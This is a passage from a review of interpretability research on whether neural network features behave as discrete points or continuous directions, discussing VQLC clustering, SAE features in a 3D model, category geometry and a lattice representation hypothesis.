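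VQLC's lead over k-means was often small, and k-means sometimes did better. For news articles in RoBERTa, the average change was 0.726 for VQLC and 0.718 for k-means. VQLC's clearest advantage was that it used fewer computing resources. With 500,000 activation vectors, it needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.5 for k-means.

In Qwen, VQLC also had larger effects than concepts based on SAE features, at 0.296 against 0.058 on film reviews. For the SAE concepts, Yu and colleagues grouped activation vectors by their most active feature, then removed the direction of each group's average rather than the SAE's own directions. The comparison is therefore of two ways of forming clusters, and the SAE version ignores every active feature except the strongest.

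Both studies test codes by removing directions, which is their main weakness as evidence for points. If sentiment were an ordinary direction, positive and negative texts would have different centroids, and removing the direction of either centroid could change the prediction. A test of the codes as points would replace the activation vector with a code and check whether the model still worked. CLVQ-VAE's success at predicting the higher layer doesn't settle this either, because its main version also gives the decoder the unquantized vectors.

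### Features that switch in a 3D model

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, found more direct signs of on-off behaviour. They studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a three-dimensional object into thousands of short vectors and then reconstructs the object from them. Each vector is linked to a point on the object. They trained an SAE with 512 features on the vectors from 53,000 objects.

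Most features were active in stripes. A feature might be active on points within one or more bands along an axis and inactive elsewhere. The network therefore seemed to represent a point's position by which features were active, although position is continuous and three directions would be enough to represent it.

Miao and colleagues then removed features gradually, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, in 848,000 interventions. If a feature's strength encoded position, weakening it should have made parts of the object slide along the axis. In the example they show, parts instead disappeared and reappeared elsewhere. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. When the researchers replaced one position feature with another at the same strength, parts of the object moved to the second feature's region and kept their shape.

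Their explanation starts from how networks learn features. In a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by a strength, the gradient for each vector is proportional to its strength, so a feature active at 0.1 is learned a tenth as fast from the same error as one active at 1. This could favour features that are strongly active when present, but it doesn't explain why they should have only two levels, since a feature whose strength varied between 1 and 3 would also be learned quickly.

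The stripes have other possible causes. Dora-VAE receives each point's coordinates in a positional encoding, which usually consists of waves that repeat along each axis, so the pattern may already be in the input. SAEs also tend to divide a continuous curve into short stretches, each with its own feature.

The sudden jumps are stronger evidence, but a continuous representation could produce them too. If positions lay along a curve, removing one SAE feature would push the vector off the curve instead of along it, and the decoder might then place the part somewhere else entirely. A more informative test would be to move gradually between the vectors for two neighbouring points and see whether the reconstructed part slides or jumps.

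### Categories as vectors of fixed length

Some concepts should be either present or absent because of what they mean. For example, a sparrow is an animal and a table isn't, and few things fall in between. Park, Choe and colleagues studied such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word and changed their coordinates in a way that leaves the model's predictions the same.

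They found that a category behaves like a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Words in the category have about the same projection on this vector, and other words have a projection near zero. If the animal vector is (2, 0), "dog" might be at (2, 1.5), "sparrow" at (2, −0.7) and "table" at (0, 1.1). The first coordinate shows whether a word names an animal, and the second distinguishes words in other ways. More specific categories add perpendicular vectors, so going from "animal" to "bird" doesn't change a word's projection on the animal vector.

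In the formula that covers both views, each category has a coefficient of 0 or 1, as the point view predicts. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a shape with one category vector at each corner, much like a group of archetypes. But the finding concerns the vectors for words in the vocabulary, which are the same in every text. The activation vector for an ambiguous or unusual animal in a sentence could still have a coefficient between 0 and 1.

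Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this approach defines a category only by its members and not by the attributes they share. Xiong instead builds regions out of directions. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where every relevant projection is above its threshold. Eagles must meet all the conditions for birds plus others, such as hunting, so their region lies inside the region for birds. Things that are both birds and pets occupy the overlap of the bird and pet regions.

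Real activations don't separate perfectly, so Xiong replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. The probability that an object has an attribute is *σ*(*α*(*p* − *τ*)), where *p* is the projection, *τ* is the threshold and *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 1 and *α* = 4, a projection of 1.5 gives a probability of 88%. With *α* = 20, it gives more than 99.9%. The value of *α* therefore determines whether the same activation vector looks like a matter of degree or an almost certain yes. To find out which it is for the network, researchers would have to measure how sharply its output changes near the threshold.

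Xiong's regions also lead to a different prediction about steering than Fel and colleagues make. A region defined only by minimum projections has no upper limit, so an activation vector still counts as feathered however far it moves along the feather direction. If concepts are mixtures of archetypes, moving far enough in that direction takes the vector past the landmark, and the concept should weaken.
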